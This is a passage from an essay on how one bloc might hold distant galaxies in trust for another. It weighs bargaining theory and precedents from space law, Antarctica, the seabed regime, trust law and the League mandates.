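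Suppose Bloc B has an even chance of winning a war today, but will have one chance in ten after Bloc A has built its industry in space. The period before then accounts for a twentieth of the total value at stake, and a war would also cost Bloc B a twentieth of the total. If Bloc B fights now, it can expect 45%. If it waits, it gets just under 10% even if Bloc A concedes everything in the meantime, because afterwards Bloc A only has to offer enough to make war not worth fighting. (In the formula, δ is 0.95 and C is 1, so the left side is 0.355 and the right side is 0.0025.) *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds.

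Powell (2006) argues that even when a prize cannot be divided, the underlying problem is commitment. There are billions of galaxies to share out, but only one Andromeda. The blocs could draw lots for it, but the loser might not respect the draw.

Distance removes most of the remaining reasons to keep the promise. Suppose Bloc A's probes travel to Andromeda at 0.99c and refuse to hand it over. The probes take about 2.5 million years to arrive, the evidence takes as long to reach Earth, and a punitive fleet takes as long again to reach Andromeda, for a total of about 7.5 million years. If Bloc B had even a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing the will or the means to punish, the chance that it would still have both when the fleet arrived would be about one in 1,900. Evidence from most of the galaxies that fast probes could reach would never arrive at Earth.

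Restraint would therefore have to be built into the probes before launch, so that Bloc A has no later decision to make. If the probes cannot obey Bloc A alone, that restraint does not depend on the goodwill of Bloc A's future leaders. But a probe that rigidly follows fixed rules will handle unforeseen cases badly, and the more judgement a probe has, the more its makers' choices matter. A reasonable compromise may be to give the probes wide judgement over their own survival and very little over who may enter.

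### What might hold Bloc A back

Bloc A may have good reasons to behave well. States that held territories in trust in the twentieth century faced some similar pressures, though their territories were within reach.

Bloc A's leaders may keep their promise for fear of their own public. Fearon lists domestic political costs among the ways a leader can make a pledge believable, since voters may punish a leader who breaks it. He notes that this cannot work for a leader whose position is perfectly secure. It also assumes that Bloc A's voters would object to a broken promise that benefits them. They would gain little from keeping Bloc B's galaxies, though, so even modest embarrassment might outweigh the benefit, unless a determined group cared very much about who fills the universe.

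Reputation could also matter in the blocs' ordinary dealings over trade or security, which would continue during the century of custody. Grossman and Hart accept that reputation helps people keep informal agreements, but they see no clear reason why it should affect who owns what. A good reputation is therefore a reason to sign an agreement with Bloc A, but not to give it control.

Partners may have leverage over Bloc A while it is building the probes. *How to make the future better* suggests that democracies other than the United States could build up their role in the supply chain for computer chips, to stop any one country from dominating after the arrival of AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. A country that made an essential part of the probes could withhold it until satisfied with the rules. That leverage would end at launch, or earlier if Bloc A's machines learned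 to make the part, so the country would have to secure lasting safeguards before then.

Mutual vulnerability restrains Bloc A for as long as Bloc B could destroy its launcher, but it also tempts both sides to strike first. In Fearon's model, a peaceful division can hold only if

p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B,

where p_f is A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if it is attacked. The costs of war to each side, c_A and c_B, are shares of what is at stake. If the launcher is so exposed that Bloc A would win 80% of the time by striking first and 30% otherwise, a war would have to cost the two sides together more than half the stake for any peaceful division to be safe. Fearon doubts that this danger often causes wars by itself. He finds that even the leaders of 1914, who thought it a great advantage to attack first, did not reason in this way. He thinks that first-strike advantages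 mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

Bloc A also has a selfish reason to launch probes that it cannot command. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give away some of its future strength to make an attack on it less likely. He suggests that great powers did something similar when they offered each other "compensation" for gains in territory. By launching such probes, Bloc A would give up the advantage that might provoke Bloc B to attack.

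Neutrality may have a drawback, however, because people often neglect things they have no stake in. In another of Hart and Moore's yacht examples, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon who hires the yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. A three-way split gives him 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef splits the 240 with him alone and gets 120, so he learns it. An international office that maintained the transmitters and guarded the keys for a century, with no share of the galaxy to look forward to, might also lose interest, and its budget could be the first to shrink. The AI on a probe would need no such reward if its training worked.

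Bloc A might not build the probes for only an equal share, though this worry looks small if, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, the whole launch uses a few hours of the Sun's output. Bloc B could also pay half, since energy and materials are easy to count. Careful work is much harder to pay for, and engineers who expect their side to gain no control might test less thoroughly. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, observes that residual control, meaning control over decisions the contract leaves open, sometimes works best with one owner and sometimes when split among several. Grossman and Hart show that when one party hardly cares about these decisions, the other can control them with little harm. Bloc A's engineers could therefore decide how a probe repairs itself, while both blocs kept joint control over who may enter and when the guard leaves.

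### Outgrowing everyone else first

All these restraints work only if Bloc B still matters to Bloc A. Bloc B could stop mattering before any probe leaves for the stars if Bloc A used a brief lead to take the Solar System's resources and gain lasting superiority, as MacAskill warns in *How to make the future better*.

Suppose that two blocs build collectors around the Sun and each doubles its total at the same rate until they have used all the sunlight. If one of them starts n doublings earlier, its final share is

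2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1).

A head start of one doubling gives the leader a 67% share, three give it 89%, and five give it 97%. The shorter the doubling time, the shorter the lead needed. If the collectors doubled every five years, a 97% share would require a lead of 25 years, but if they doubled every month, five months would be enough.

The formula assumes that both blocs have access to the same materials, that neither trades with the other, and that the leader doesn't interfere. Trade or a shortage of some rare element could let the follower catch up. If the leader used its early advantage to block the follower's access to the Sun, it could get everything. The blocs may also start at nearly the same time, and then no large lead would open. One actor could also pull ahead on Earth, through AI and automated factories, and win before it needed any collectors, which would leave Bloc B in the same position.

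Bloc A's control of 97% of the Sun's output would severely weaken custody even if every probe were neutral. Its fallback in the bargaining formula would be close to 100, so it would gain almost nothing from Bloc B's consent. An earlier agreement might not survive either. The probes obey the joint body, which meets on Earth, within easy reach of Bloc A. Bloc A could pressure the delegates until they voted to give it everything, and the probes in other galaxies would carry out the valid order without any tampering.

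MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before that happens. Diplomats would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

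Bloc B could also ask for a limit built into the probes. For example, the probes might reject any instruction that gives one bloc more than 70% of the galaxies, whoever signs it. This would protect Bloc B even if Bloc A controlled the joint body. But it would also prevent the joint body from freely choosing a division that exceeded the limit, and the probes would need a definition of a bloc that still made sense a century later.

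## Holding without owning in existing law

Existing law separates holding from owning in outer space, Antarctica, the deep seabed, private trusts and occupied territory, and Bloc A and Bloc B could borrow from any of these. The legal texts show what states and courts were willing to promise, and sometimes what they refused. Judging whether a holder kept its promise also requires a record of what people did afterwards. For most of these arrangements, that record is a few decades long and concerns places that a ship or a plane can reach.

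### Probes under the Outer Space Treaty

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (reprinted in United Nations, 2002) bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Bloc A could therefore guard a galaxy for a million years without gaining title to it. But under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it, both in space and on a celestial body, and landing does not change who owns the craft.

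Suppose Bloc A registers a probe that settles on an asteroid in Andromeda. Nobody may own the asteroid, but only Bloc A may lawfully command the probe. If the probe can keep everyone else away, Bloc A has what Hart and Moore call ownership. Bloc B's lawyers could argue that shutting others out forever is appropriation "by any other means", and that Article I guarantees all states free access to every part of a celestial body. Bloc A's lawyers could answer that the probe is only protecting itself, and the treaty provides no court to decide between them.

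The treaty is stricter about weapons. Article IV bans military bases, fortifications and weapons tests on celestial bodies, and bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space. It would almost certainly prohibit a garrison around every star, but would easily allow a dormant seed or a few sensors.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to give them "authorization and continuing supervision". No state could continuously supervise a probe in Andromeda. Article VIII fits self-replicating machines badly, because it gives a state jurisdiction over an object "launched into outer space", and after the first landing almost every probe is a copy that nobody launched. If the copies fall outside the article, no state has clear jurisdiction over most of the fleet. Bloc A might still direct the copies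 while denying responsibility for them.

Under the Registration Convention of 1975, states that launch an object together must choose one of themselves to register it. The same clause lets them make a separate agreement about jurisdiction and control, as the partners in the International Space Station did, so the blocs could lawfully share command of the probes even though only one state would register each probe.

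Article XII gives states a right to visit each other's stations, installations and vehicles on celestial bodies, with reasonable notice and "on a basis of reciprocity". The right is useless in another galaxy, but it would matter a great deal if Bloc A built its probes on the Moon or Mercury. Bloc A might argue, though, that a state with no station of its own has nothing to offer in return. The right does not cover a factory on Earth or in orbit.

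Article II would also prevent the joint body from awarding Andromeda to Bloc B as sovereign territory without a new treaty or an amendment, because it has no exception for a later division. An amendment binds only the states that accept it. Any state can leave the treaty on a year's notice, so Bloc A could launch its probes legally, withdraw, and claim the galaxies long before any probe reached them.

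The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that jurisdiction weakens with distance, and that authority in space will pass to whoever runs the relays, docking queues and fuel depots. The essay offers analogies rather than evidence, but one is useful. The G7 countries enforced a price cap on Russian oil by controlling access to shipping, finance and insurance, which let them influence ships they never boarded. Bloc B could not put that kind of pressure on a custodial probe, because the probe needs no insurer or port.

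### Taking resources from a place nobody owns

The Outer Space Treaty does not specify whether someone who digs up part of an asteroid owns the rock. Under Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement, the Moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind, and placing equipment on the surface creates no right of ownership. The parties also agree to set up an international regime for mining when mining is about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

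Bloc A could use that last phrase to ask for more than an equal share. The timing is also awkward, because once mining is nearly feasible, everyone knows who is ahead and the leader has the least reason to make concessions. The agreement has fewer than twenty parties, which do not include the United States, Russia or China, and it covers only the Solar System.

The United States took a different approach in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, which lets an American company own, use and sell material it recovers from an asteroid, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the ocean.

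The comparison with fishing works as long as plenty of fish remain. Self-replicating machines could dismantle a whole planet, and under a rule like the American one the builder could own every piece without claiming the planet. Bloc B would therefore need a limit on what the probes may extract as well as a ban on claims.

The Artemis Accords, which eight states signed in 2020 and dozens more have joined, adopt the American position on extraction. They also introduce safety zones. A state operating on the Moon can announce an area where others' activities might cause harmful interference, and others are expected to coordinate with it before entering. The zone should be reasonable in size, respect free access and end when the operation ends. The Accords are political commitments and are not legally binding. China and Russia have not signed them.

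A safety zone suits a mine or a landing pad. A custodian's operation is guarding, so its safety zone would last as long as it kept guarding, and a custodian with probes at every star could declare the whole galaxy a safety zone. Bloc B should be wary of any clause that lets the custodian decide how much space it needs.

The United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space set up a working group on space resources in 2021, and the group has been drafting recommended principles under a plan that runs to 2027. The committee works by consensus, so Bloc A could block any text that restrained builders. Even if the committee agreed on principles, they would only be recommendations, and the group deals with mining close to Earth.

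### Frozen claims in Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. Article IV let each state sign without giving up its position (United Nations, 1961). While the treaty is in force, nothing anyone does counts for or against a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* notes that the United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", while other countries recognise no claims at all.

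The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims has lasted for more than sixty years, and legal texts alone cannot explain why. Article IV probably helped by removing the legal reward for building more bases than a rival, but states did not rely on it completely. In 1978 the Argentine government flew a pregnant Argentine woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth, presumably because someone thought the birth might one day strengthen Argentina's claim.

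Inspection probably helped too. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty opens every station and all equipment to inspectors at all times, without the reciprocity and advance notice that the Outer Space Treaty requires. An inspector can reach any base within days or weeks, and a state that cheated would have to deal with the others in ordinary diplomacy the following year.

The Antarctic Treaty may have succeeded mainly because Antarctica has offered little profit. The parties negotiated rules for mining and adopted them in 1988 as the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. Its preamble requires the rules to be acceptable both to states that claim territory and to states that recognise no claims. Australia and France refused to join, and the convention never came into force. A 1991 protocol banned mining instead. No state has yet had to give up a profitable Antarctic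 mine to keep the treaty, so its success is weak evidence about what happens when the territory or resources held in trust are valuable and within reach.

A custody arrangement could easily copy Article IV. The probes' presence would then have no effect on the later division, and neither bloc would have to give up its view of what is fair. But the article only freezes the legal effects of activity. In Antarctica this is almost enough, because a base occupies a tiny part of the continent and another state can build one next door. Self-replicating probes could fill every star system, and then Bloc A would hold the galaxy whether or not it had a legal claim to it.

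To reproduce the Antarctic conditions, both blocs would have to put probes in each galaxy, with neither able to shut the other out. If the two fleets were armed, each would have a reason to strike first, because defenders have little advantage inside a single galaxy. Unarmed fleets would be safer but could not stop anyone else.

### Reserved areas on the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority administers the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which lawyers call the Area, for more than 170 members. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, no state may claim the Area or its minerals, and mining there must benefit humankind as a whole. The Authority's 36-member Council includes a group for the largest consumers of the minerals and another for the largest investors, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). If the blocs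 copied this design, Bloc A would sit on the joint body as an investor because it had built the probes.

The Convention keeps a share of mining sites for countries that cannot yet mine. A company that wants a site must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise. The company has no reason to divide the area unfairly, because it doesn't know which part it will get.

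The blocs could divide galaxies in the same way. Bloc A would sort its targets into two halves, Bloc B would choose one, and neither would need to trust the other's idea of a fair share. But the method works only if the chooser can judge the halves. If only Bloc A knew of a flaw in the probes it had assigned to the more attractive half, Bloc B might choose badly.

Reserved areas also show how the people a reserve is meant for can lose control of it. Poor countries rarely have the money or equipment to explore the seabed themselves. In 2011 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru (now called Naoero), signed a 15-year contract to explore a reserved area. The company is a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. Sponsorship may still bring Naoero income and influence, but the parent company has the ships and the data.

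The Authority's members are trying to address this problem by defining "effective control", which determines who may use reserved areas and which state must sponsor a contractor. At the July 2026 session, delegates favoured a factual test. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that one regional group wanted to look at ownership, voting rights, finance and who influences key decisions, and to review these throughout a contract. One delegate raised the case of a parent company that overrules the sponsoring state's instructions. Bloc B could apply the same test to a probe by asking who can overrule whom, whatever the register shows.

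The pressure on the Authority comes largely from the United States, which never ratified the Convention. Congress passed a seabed mining law in 1980 as an interim measure while the treaty talks continued, and the law is still in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up deep-sea mining. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the American licences, introduced a combined application for exploration and mining in January 2026. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres, parts of which its sister companies were already exploring under contract with the Authority.

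A second application covers about 122,000 square kilometres, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes Notice of Intent in the Federal Register* (2026). Together, the two applications equal about 15% of the area under the Authority's contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific that draws the most interest. Companies have requested or received from the United States a total area about half the size of the Authority's, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some of these claims overlap the areas reserved for developing countries.

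The American government argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, has called any unilateral mining a violation of international law. The Metals Company expects a decision on its first application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). In *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, amandavandyke reports that a NOAA official at an industry conference promised a first mining permit within 12 months. Nobody has started commercial seabed mining yet.

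The dispute has also tested how the Authority polices its own contractors. In 2025 the Council began an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their contracts, and Nauru Ocean Resources sued to stop it. In July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions to the company, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). Antsygina notes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that this case and a parallel one from Tonga were the first contentious cases the chamber had received, although the Convention had been in force since 1994.

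Two days after the ruling, the Council extended the company's contract by five years, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* reports that governments stressed this was "not a sign of approval". The inquiry is still open. The court restrained both the overseer and the company it oversees, which is more than any space treaty offers. An overseer can also renew a holder's contract while suspecting it of breaking the rules, so Bloc B would have to decide beforehand whether a suspected custodian stays in place during an inquiry.

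Supporters of custody can cite the fact that nobody has mined the seabed in the four decades since the Convention, though for most of that time mining would have been unprofitable. The serious challenge began when mining looked feasible, and it came from the United States, a powerful state that had never agreed to the rules. The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001 but is still drafting the rules for mining itself. A NOAA spokeswoman defended the American law partly by noting that experts had had "forty-six years to study and express their concerns". A joint body that took a century to divide the galaxies would face the same argument from any state that could launch, and would find it harder to answer if it had missed its own deadlines.

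### Trustees and occupiers

Private law sets much stricter rules for a holder than any of these treaties do. In the English case of *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease. The judge accepted that this looked harsh, since anyone else could have taken it, but he feared what trustees would do if the rule were looser.

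This duty of loyalty bans self-dealing, so a trustee may not buy the trust's property or profit from his position without permission. Applied strictly, the ban would prevent Bloc A, the builder, from receiving any galaxy it guarded. But a trustee can also be a beneficiary if the terms allow it, so the blocs could write Bloc A's maximum share into the agreement before launch. Any gain beyond that share would belong to the others, even if Bloc A acquired it honestly.

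A trustee must also keep accounts and show them to the beneficiaries. If his records are missing, a court may presume the facts against him. The blocs could adopt that presumption for the nearer galaxies. If the probes in one failed to report on time, Bloc A would owe Bloc B a galaxy of equal value from its own share. This would give Bloc A a strong reason to make the reporting work, though it would owe as much for an innocent breakdown as for a theft. If the rule also covered galaxies too distant to report at all, Bloc A would be penalised even though the expansion of the universe made reporting impossible.

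It is hard to hold property in trust for beneficiaries nobody can identify. In England, a private trust fails if the court cannot tell whom it is meant to benefit, because someone has to be able to enforce it. The law allows trusts for people not yet born, and a court can approve changes on their behalf. But an interest must normally vest in an actual person within 125 years, partly so that the dead do not control property forever. That limit would allow a century of custody but not a period of reflection lasting thousands of years.

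Holding galaxies for humanity in general is more like running a charity. A charity has a public purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and the Attorney General can sue on the public's behalf if its trustees misbehave. The joint body would need a similar office, with no claim of its own, that had the right to object on behalf of people who don't exist yet. Trust law also assumes that an owner handed over the property, and the property normally goes back to that owner if the trust fails. Nobody owned Andromeda, so the blocs would have to write their own rule for what happens if their trust fails.

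Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant used the language of trusteeship for governing territories, but the law of war gives an occupying state a more limited role. Under Article 55 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, the state is only the administrator and "usufructuary" of public land, forests and buildings in the territory it occupies. This means it may use them and take what they produce but must preserve them. For example, it could sell the timber that a forest normally yields each year but could not clear the forest.

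The distinction between fruits and capital suits custody well. A probe that ran on starlight would be taking fruits, since the star would radiate the light whether or not anyone collected it. Dismantling a planet to build collectors would consume the capital. The first small factory is harder to classify because it has to dig up some rock to copy itself. The rule would need an explicit allowance for that.

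Israel's occupation of the West Bank, which began in 1967, shows how the duty can loosen over time. In 2011 the Israeli Supreme Court rejected a petition by the human rights group Yesh Din against Israeli-run quarries there, reasoning partly that such a long occupation called for a more flexible reading of the occupier's powers. In 2024 the International Court of Justice found in an advisory opinion that Israel's use of natural resources there breached its obligations. The opinion did not bind Israel, and by then the quarries had been removing stone for decades. Bloc B would want a tribunal that Bloc A does not appoint to settle disputes about what a probe may consume, and to rule before launch.

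## The League of Nations mandates and United Nations trust territories

Between 1919 and 1994, nine governments ruled some seventeen territories under an international promise not to own them. This is the closest historical test of custody, because each trustee had physical control, an outside body watched it, and the territory was supposed to go to someone else eventually. Nearly all of the territories became independent or chose another status. Before then, some trustees mined or bombed their territories, and one stayed for more than twenty years after losing the right to be there.

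### A "sacred trust" in three classes

The First World War left the winning powers in possession of Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces. South Africa, Australia, New Zealand and Japan wanted to keep the German colonies they had occupied, but US President Woodrow Wilson opposed annexation. The compromise was Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the international body that the peace conference created. It calls the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization" and gives their "tutelage" to "advanced nations" acting for the League. Nobody asked the peoples concerned to approve this wording, which left others to judge when they could stand by themselves.

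The Allies chose the trustees, or mandatories, and nearly every territory went to the power whose troops were already there. An American commission that toured Syria in 1919 found strong opposition to French rule. France got the mandate anyway and took Damascus by force in 1920.

| Class | Territories | What the mandatory could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Palestine, Transjordan, Syria, Lebanon | Advise and assist peoples whom the Covenant provisionally recognised as independent nations |
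| B | Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, and Togo and Cameroon, each split between Britain and France | Govern directly, with no military bases, no slave trade and equal trade for all League members |
| C | South West Africa, New Guinea, Nauru, Western Samoa, Japan's Pacific islands | Govern under its own laws as "integral portions of its territory", with safeguards for the inhabitants |

Class C mandates looked very much like annexation, and the countries that held them did not even have to give other countries equal trading rights. South Africa later argued that these mandates had been "not far removed from annexation" in their practical effect. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading in *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971), holding that every class of mandate had the same purpose, since otherwise the class C territories would have been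 "disguised cessions". The ruling came fifty years after the mandates began, and South Africa had treated its mandate as a cession for most of that time.

### Supervision from Geneva

Every mandatory had to send the League a report each year. A panel of about ten experts, the Permanent Mandates Commission, read the reports, questioned an official from the mandatory government and published its minutes. From January 1923 the inhabitants could also send petitions.

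The Commission worked entirely from Geneva and could not visit a territory or hear petitioners in person. A petition from the inhabitants had to pass through the government it complained about, which added its own comments. The Commission could only advise the League's Council. A mandatory had a seat there whenever the Council discussed its territory, and decisions normally needed unanimity, so in theory it could veto any criticism of itself. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (1966), none ever did, because the Council worked hard to reach conclusions that the mandatory could accept. The lack of vetoes is weak evidence that supervision was effective, since a supervisor that needs the trustee's agreement will tend to ask for little.

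In 1922 South African forces, supported by aircraft, attacked the Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa who had resisted a tax on their dogs, and killed about a hundred of them. The Commission published its criticism, but South Africa suffered no penalty. The Commission was more effective on questions of legal status. It objected repeatedly to South Africa's 1926 border treaty with Portugal, which described South Africa as possessing sovereignty over the territory. From 1927 the Commission had a German member, whose government hoped to recover its colonies and so had a selfish reason to insist that no mandatory owned the territory it administered.

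Bloc B could learn from this that a rival with its own claim may watch a custodian more closely than an impartial expert will. That works only while the rival keeps taking part, and Germany left the League in 1933.

### What the UN Charter changed

The League dissolved itself in April 1946, and the United Nations replaced mandates with trusteeship. Chapter XII of the UN Charter requires a trustee to lead its territory towards "self-government or independence". Article 22 of the League's Covenant had come close to promising independence, but only to class A mandates.

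The Charter also strengthened the supervisors. Under the United Nations' *Chapter XIII*, half the members of the Trusteeship Council were trustees and half were not, and it decided by majority, so no single trustee could block it. The Council could receive petitions directly from petitioners and heard them in person. It also sent a visiting mission to each territory about every three years, but the Charter required these visits to take place "at times agreed upon with the administering authority", so the trustee always had advance notice.

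The Charter restricted military use less than the Covenant had. The League had banned fortifications and naval bases in the B and C mandates. Article 84 of the Charter instead gives trust territories a part in keeping international peace, and lets the trustee use their facilities and volunteers for that purpose. A trustee could also designate all or part of a territory as a "strategic area". The Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto, supervised these areas instead of the General Assembly.

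The trusteeship system's worst gap was that a mandate became a trust territory only if the mandatory power accepted an agreement to that effect. Ten of the old mandates entered the system this way, and Italy took charge of an eleventh territory, its former colony of Somaliland. South Africa refused to place its mandate, South West Africa, under trusteeship.

### South West Africa

South Africa asked the UN in 1946 to let it absorb South West Africa, and the General Assembly declined. In July 1949 South Africa wrote to the Secretary-General that it would send no more reports, "in the interests of efficient administration". It argued that it had promised to report to the League, which no longer existed.

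The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. In *South-West Africa Cases; Advisory Opinion Concerning the International Status* (1950), the Court held by 12 votes to 2 that the mandate had survived and that South Africa had to submit its reports to the UN. It reasoned that South Africa's authority came from the mandate, so South Africa could not keep that authority without the duties. The Court held unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone, but found by 8 votes to 6 that it had no duty to sign a trusteeship agreement. The opinion was only advisory. The UN then offered South Africa supervision no stricter than the League's, and negotiated until 1959 without result.

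A judgment between states binds the parties, so Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa in November 1960. After nearly six years the judges split 7 to 7, and the president's casting vote decided the case against them. The Court ruled that a mandatory had answered to the League as a body, so individual members had no right to enforce its duties towards the inhabitants. The two countries objected that this left nobody able to enforce the trust. The majority replied that if the law gave no one that right, judges could not create it.

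Any custody agreement could fail in the same way. If the probes' builder owes its duties only to a joint body, and that body collapses or deadlocks, Bloc B may have no standing to complain. To prevent this, the agreement would have to give each party its own right to go to court.

The General Assembly revoked the mandate in October 1966 and created a council the following year to govern the territory until independence, but South Africa stayed. The Security Council declared its presence illegal in 1970, and in 1971 the World Court agreed by 13 votes to 2 that it had to leave. South Africa had pointed out that the Covenant contained no clause for revoking a mandate. The judges answered that there is a right to end an agreement after a serious breach even if the text omits it, and that this right cannot depend on the wrongdoer's consent. They could also quote Jan Smuts, the South African statesman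 who had proposed the mandate system in 1918. He had wanted the League to be able to remove a territory from a trustee that abused it, although he had other territories in mind.

South Africa told the Court that even if the mandate had lapsed, it could still govern because it had conquered the territory, had occupied it for a long time, had kept to the spirit of the trust, and governed to the benefit of inhabitants who wanted it there. The Court held that such claims could not count in a mandated territory. After a century, Bloc A could make the first three claims about Andromeda without breaking any rule. Bloc B would want the agreement to exclude them explicitly, as the Antarctic Treaty does for claims in Antarctica.

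The ruling changed little in the territory. The judges noted that calling a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it". The United Nations' history of the operation that eventually brought independence describes South Africa as the "de facto but illegal occupying Power" and the UN as the legal authority, which had never been able to govern. In 1974 the UN's council for the territory issued a decree against removing minerals without permission, but uranium from the Rössing mine still reached European buyers. South Africa also went ahead with a plan to divide the territory into ethnic "homelands", which left whites in control of more than 60% of the land.

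The South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO) decided in July 1966 to fight if necessary. In 1978 the Security Council approved a plan for elections, and its sponsors expected independence by the end of that year. The plan stalled for more than a decade, mostly because of a demand that Cuban troops first leave neighbouring Angola. A settlement between Angola, Cuba and South Africa allowed the UN operation to start in April 1989. It had nearly 8,000 people at its height. South West Africa became independent as Namibia on 21 March 1990.

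The court rulings probably helped by keeping other governments from recognising South Africa's claim. But it took a long war, sanctions and the end of the Cold War to get South Africa out, more than 23 years after the revocation. Even then, South Africa kept Walvis Bay, the territory's main port. The port had been a separate South African possession, and South Africa took it back under its own administration in 1977 after running it as part of the mandate for 55 years. Namibia received it in 1994.

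### Japan's Pacific islands

Japan seized Germany's Pacific islands north of the equator in 1914 and later received them as a class C mandate. Kobayashi's *The South Sea Islands and Japanese Mandatory Rule over Them* describes about three decades of rule from an agency on Koror in Palau. In 1933 the League condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria, and Japan gave notice that it would leave.

Japan was about to leave the League of Nations while keeping the islands it governed under a League mandate. Johnson (1933), in *The Naval Attaché in Japan (Johnson) to the Chief of Naval Operations*, passed on an unofficial statement from the Japanese naval authorities that Japan had sovereignty over the islands. The Foreign Office made a more careful case, which US State Department diplomats followed through newspaper reports. It argued that Germany had ceded its colonies to the Allies, that the Allies,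 not the League, had assigned the mandates, and that a mandatory did not have to be a League member.

Nobody tested the argument. When Britain's foreign secretary was asked in April 1933 whether the League would discuss the matter, he replied that Japan's withdrawal would not take effect for two years and that he could not yet define a position (Hansard (1933), the record of the British Parliament). An American report to the State Department found that the question had not come up in the League's Council or its Mandates Commission and was unlikely to. Japan was still sending its annual reports in May 1934, according to Hansard, and Britain still recognised it as the mandatory in March 1937 (Hansard (1937)). Governments may have preferred a trustee that still filed reports to an open annexation, and none of them was going to fight Japan over the islands.

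The reports could not establish what Japan was building in the islands. In January 1935 the League's Council asked for details of Japan's spending there. *Fortification Expenditure*, a short item in New Zealand's Northern Advocate, has the word "forts" in its account of the request, while a United Press Association message about the same meeting has "ports". One is a misprint, but it was hard to tell civilian from military building, because a harbour that can take large merchant ships can also take warships. Historians generally date serious fortification to the last few years before the Pacific war. Japan ended its cooperation with the League in 1938, and in December 1941 its bombers flew from the Marshall Islands to attack Wake Island.

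Custodial probes raise the same problem as Japan's harbours, since a factory that makes spare parts can also make weapons. Inspectors could have learned more about those harbours in a week on Saipan than the Commission learned from a decade of reports, but nobody could make a similar inspection in a distant galaxy.

Japan also settled so many of its own people in the islands that they outnumbered the islanders by the Second World War. The islands might well have stayed Japanese for good if Japan had not lost them in battle.

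### Nauru's phosphate

Nauru, the small Pacific island that now sponsors a seabed mining company, was made largely of phosphate, a valuable fertiliser. Britain, Australia and New Zealand held the mandate jointly, and Australia ran the island. In 1919, before the League had confirmed the mandate, the three governments agreed to buy out the company mining the phosphate and share the output. For most of the next five decades they supplied it to their own farmers at cost, well below the world price, and paid the Nauruans a small royalty.

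The UN took over supervision of Nauru in 1947, and visiting missions reported on the mining. The Trusteeship Council pressed for higher royalties and eventually for independence, which came on 31 January 1968. By then the miners had stripped about a third of the island down to jagged coral that could not be farmed. Australia had suggested moving the whole population to an island off Queensland, but the Nauruans refused.

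In 1989 Nauru sued Australia at the World Court for the cost of restoring the land mined before independence. Australia objected that the General Assembly had ended the trusteeship without reserving any such claim, and that Britain and New Zealand were not parties to the case. The Court rejected both arguments in 1992. The following year Australia settled for 107 million Australian dollars, and Britain and New Zealand contributed later.

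Nauru's inhabitants could go to court only after Nauru became a state. By then the phosphate already mined was gone, and Nauru's own government went on to mine most of what was left. For a galaxy held in trust, the equivalent loss would be whatever resources the probes use up while guarding it. A court might one day award compensation, but it would need evidence of what the probes had used.

### Nuclear tests in a strategic trust

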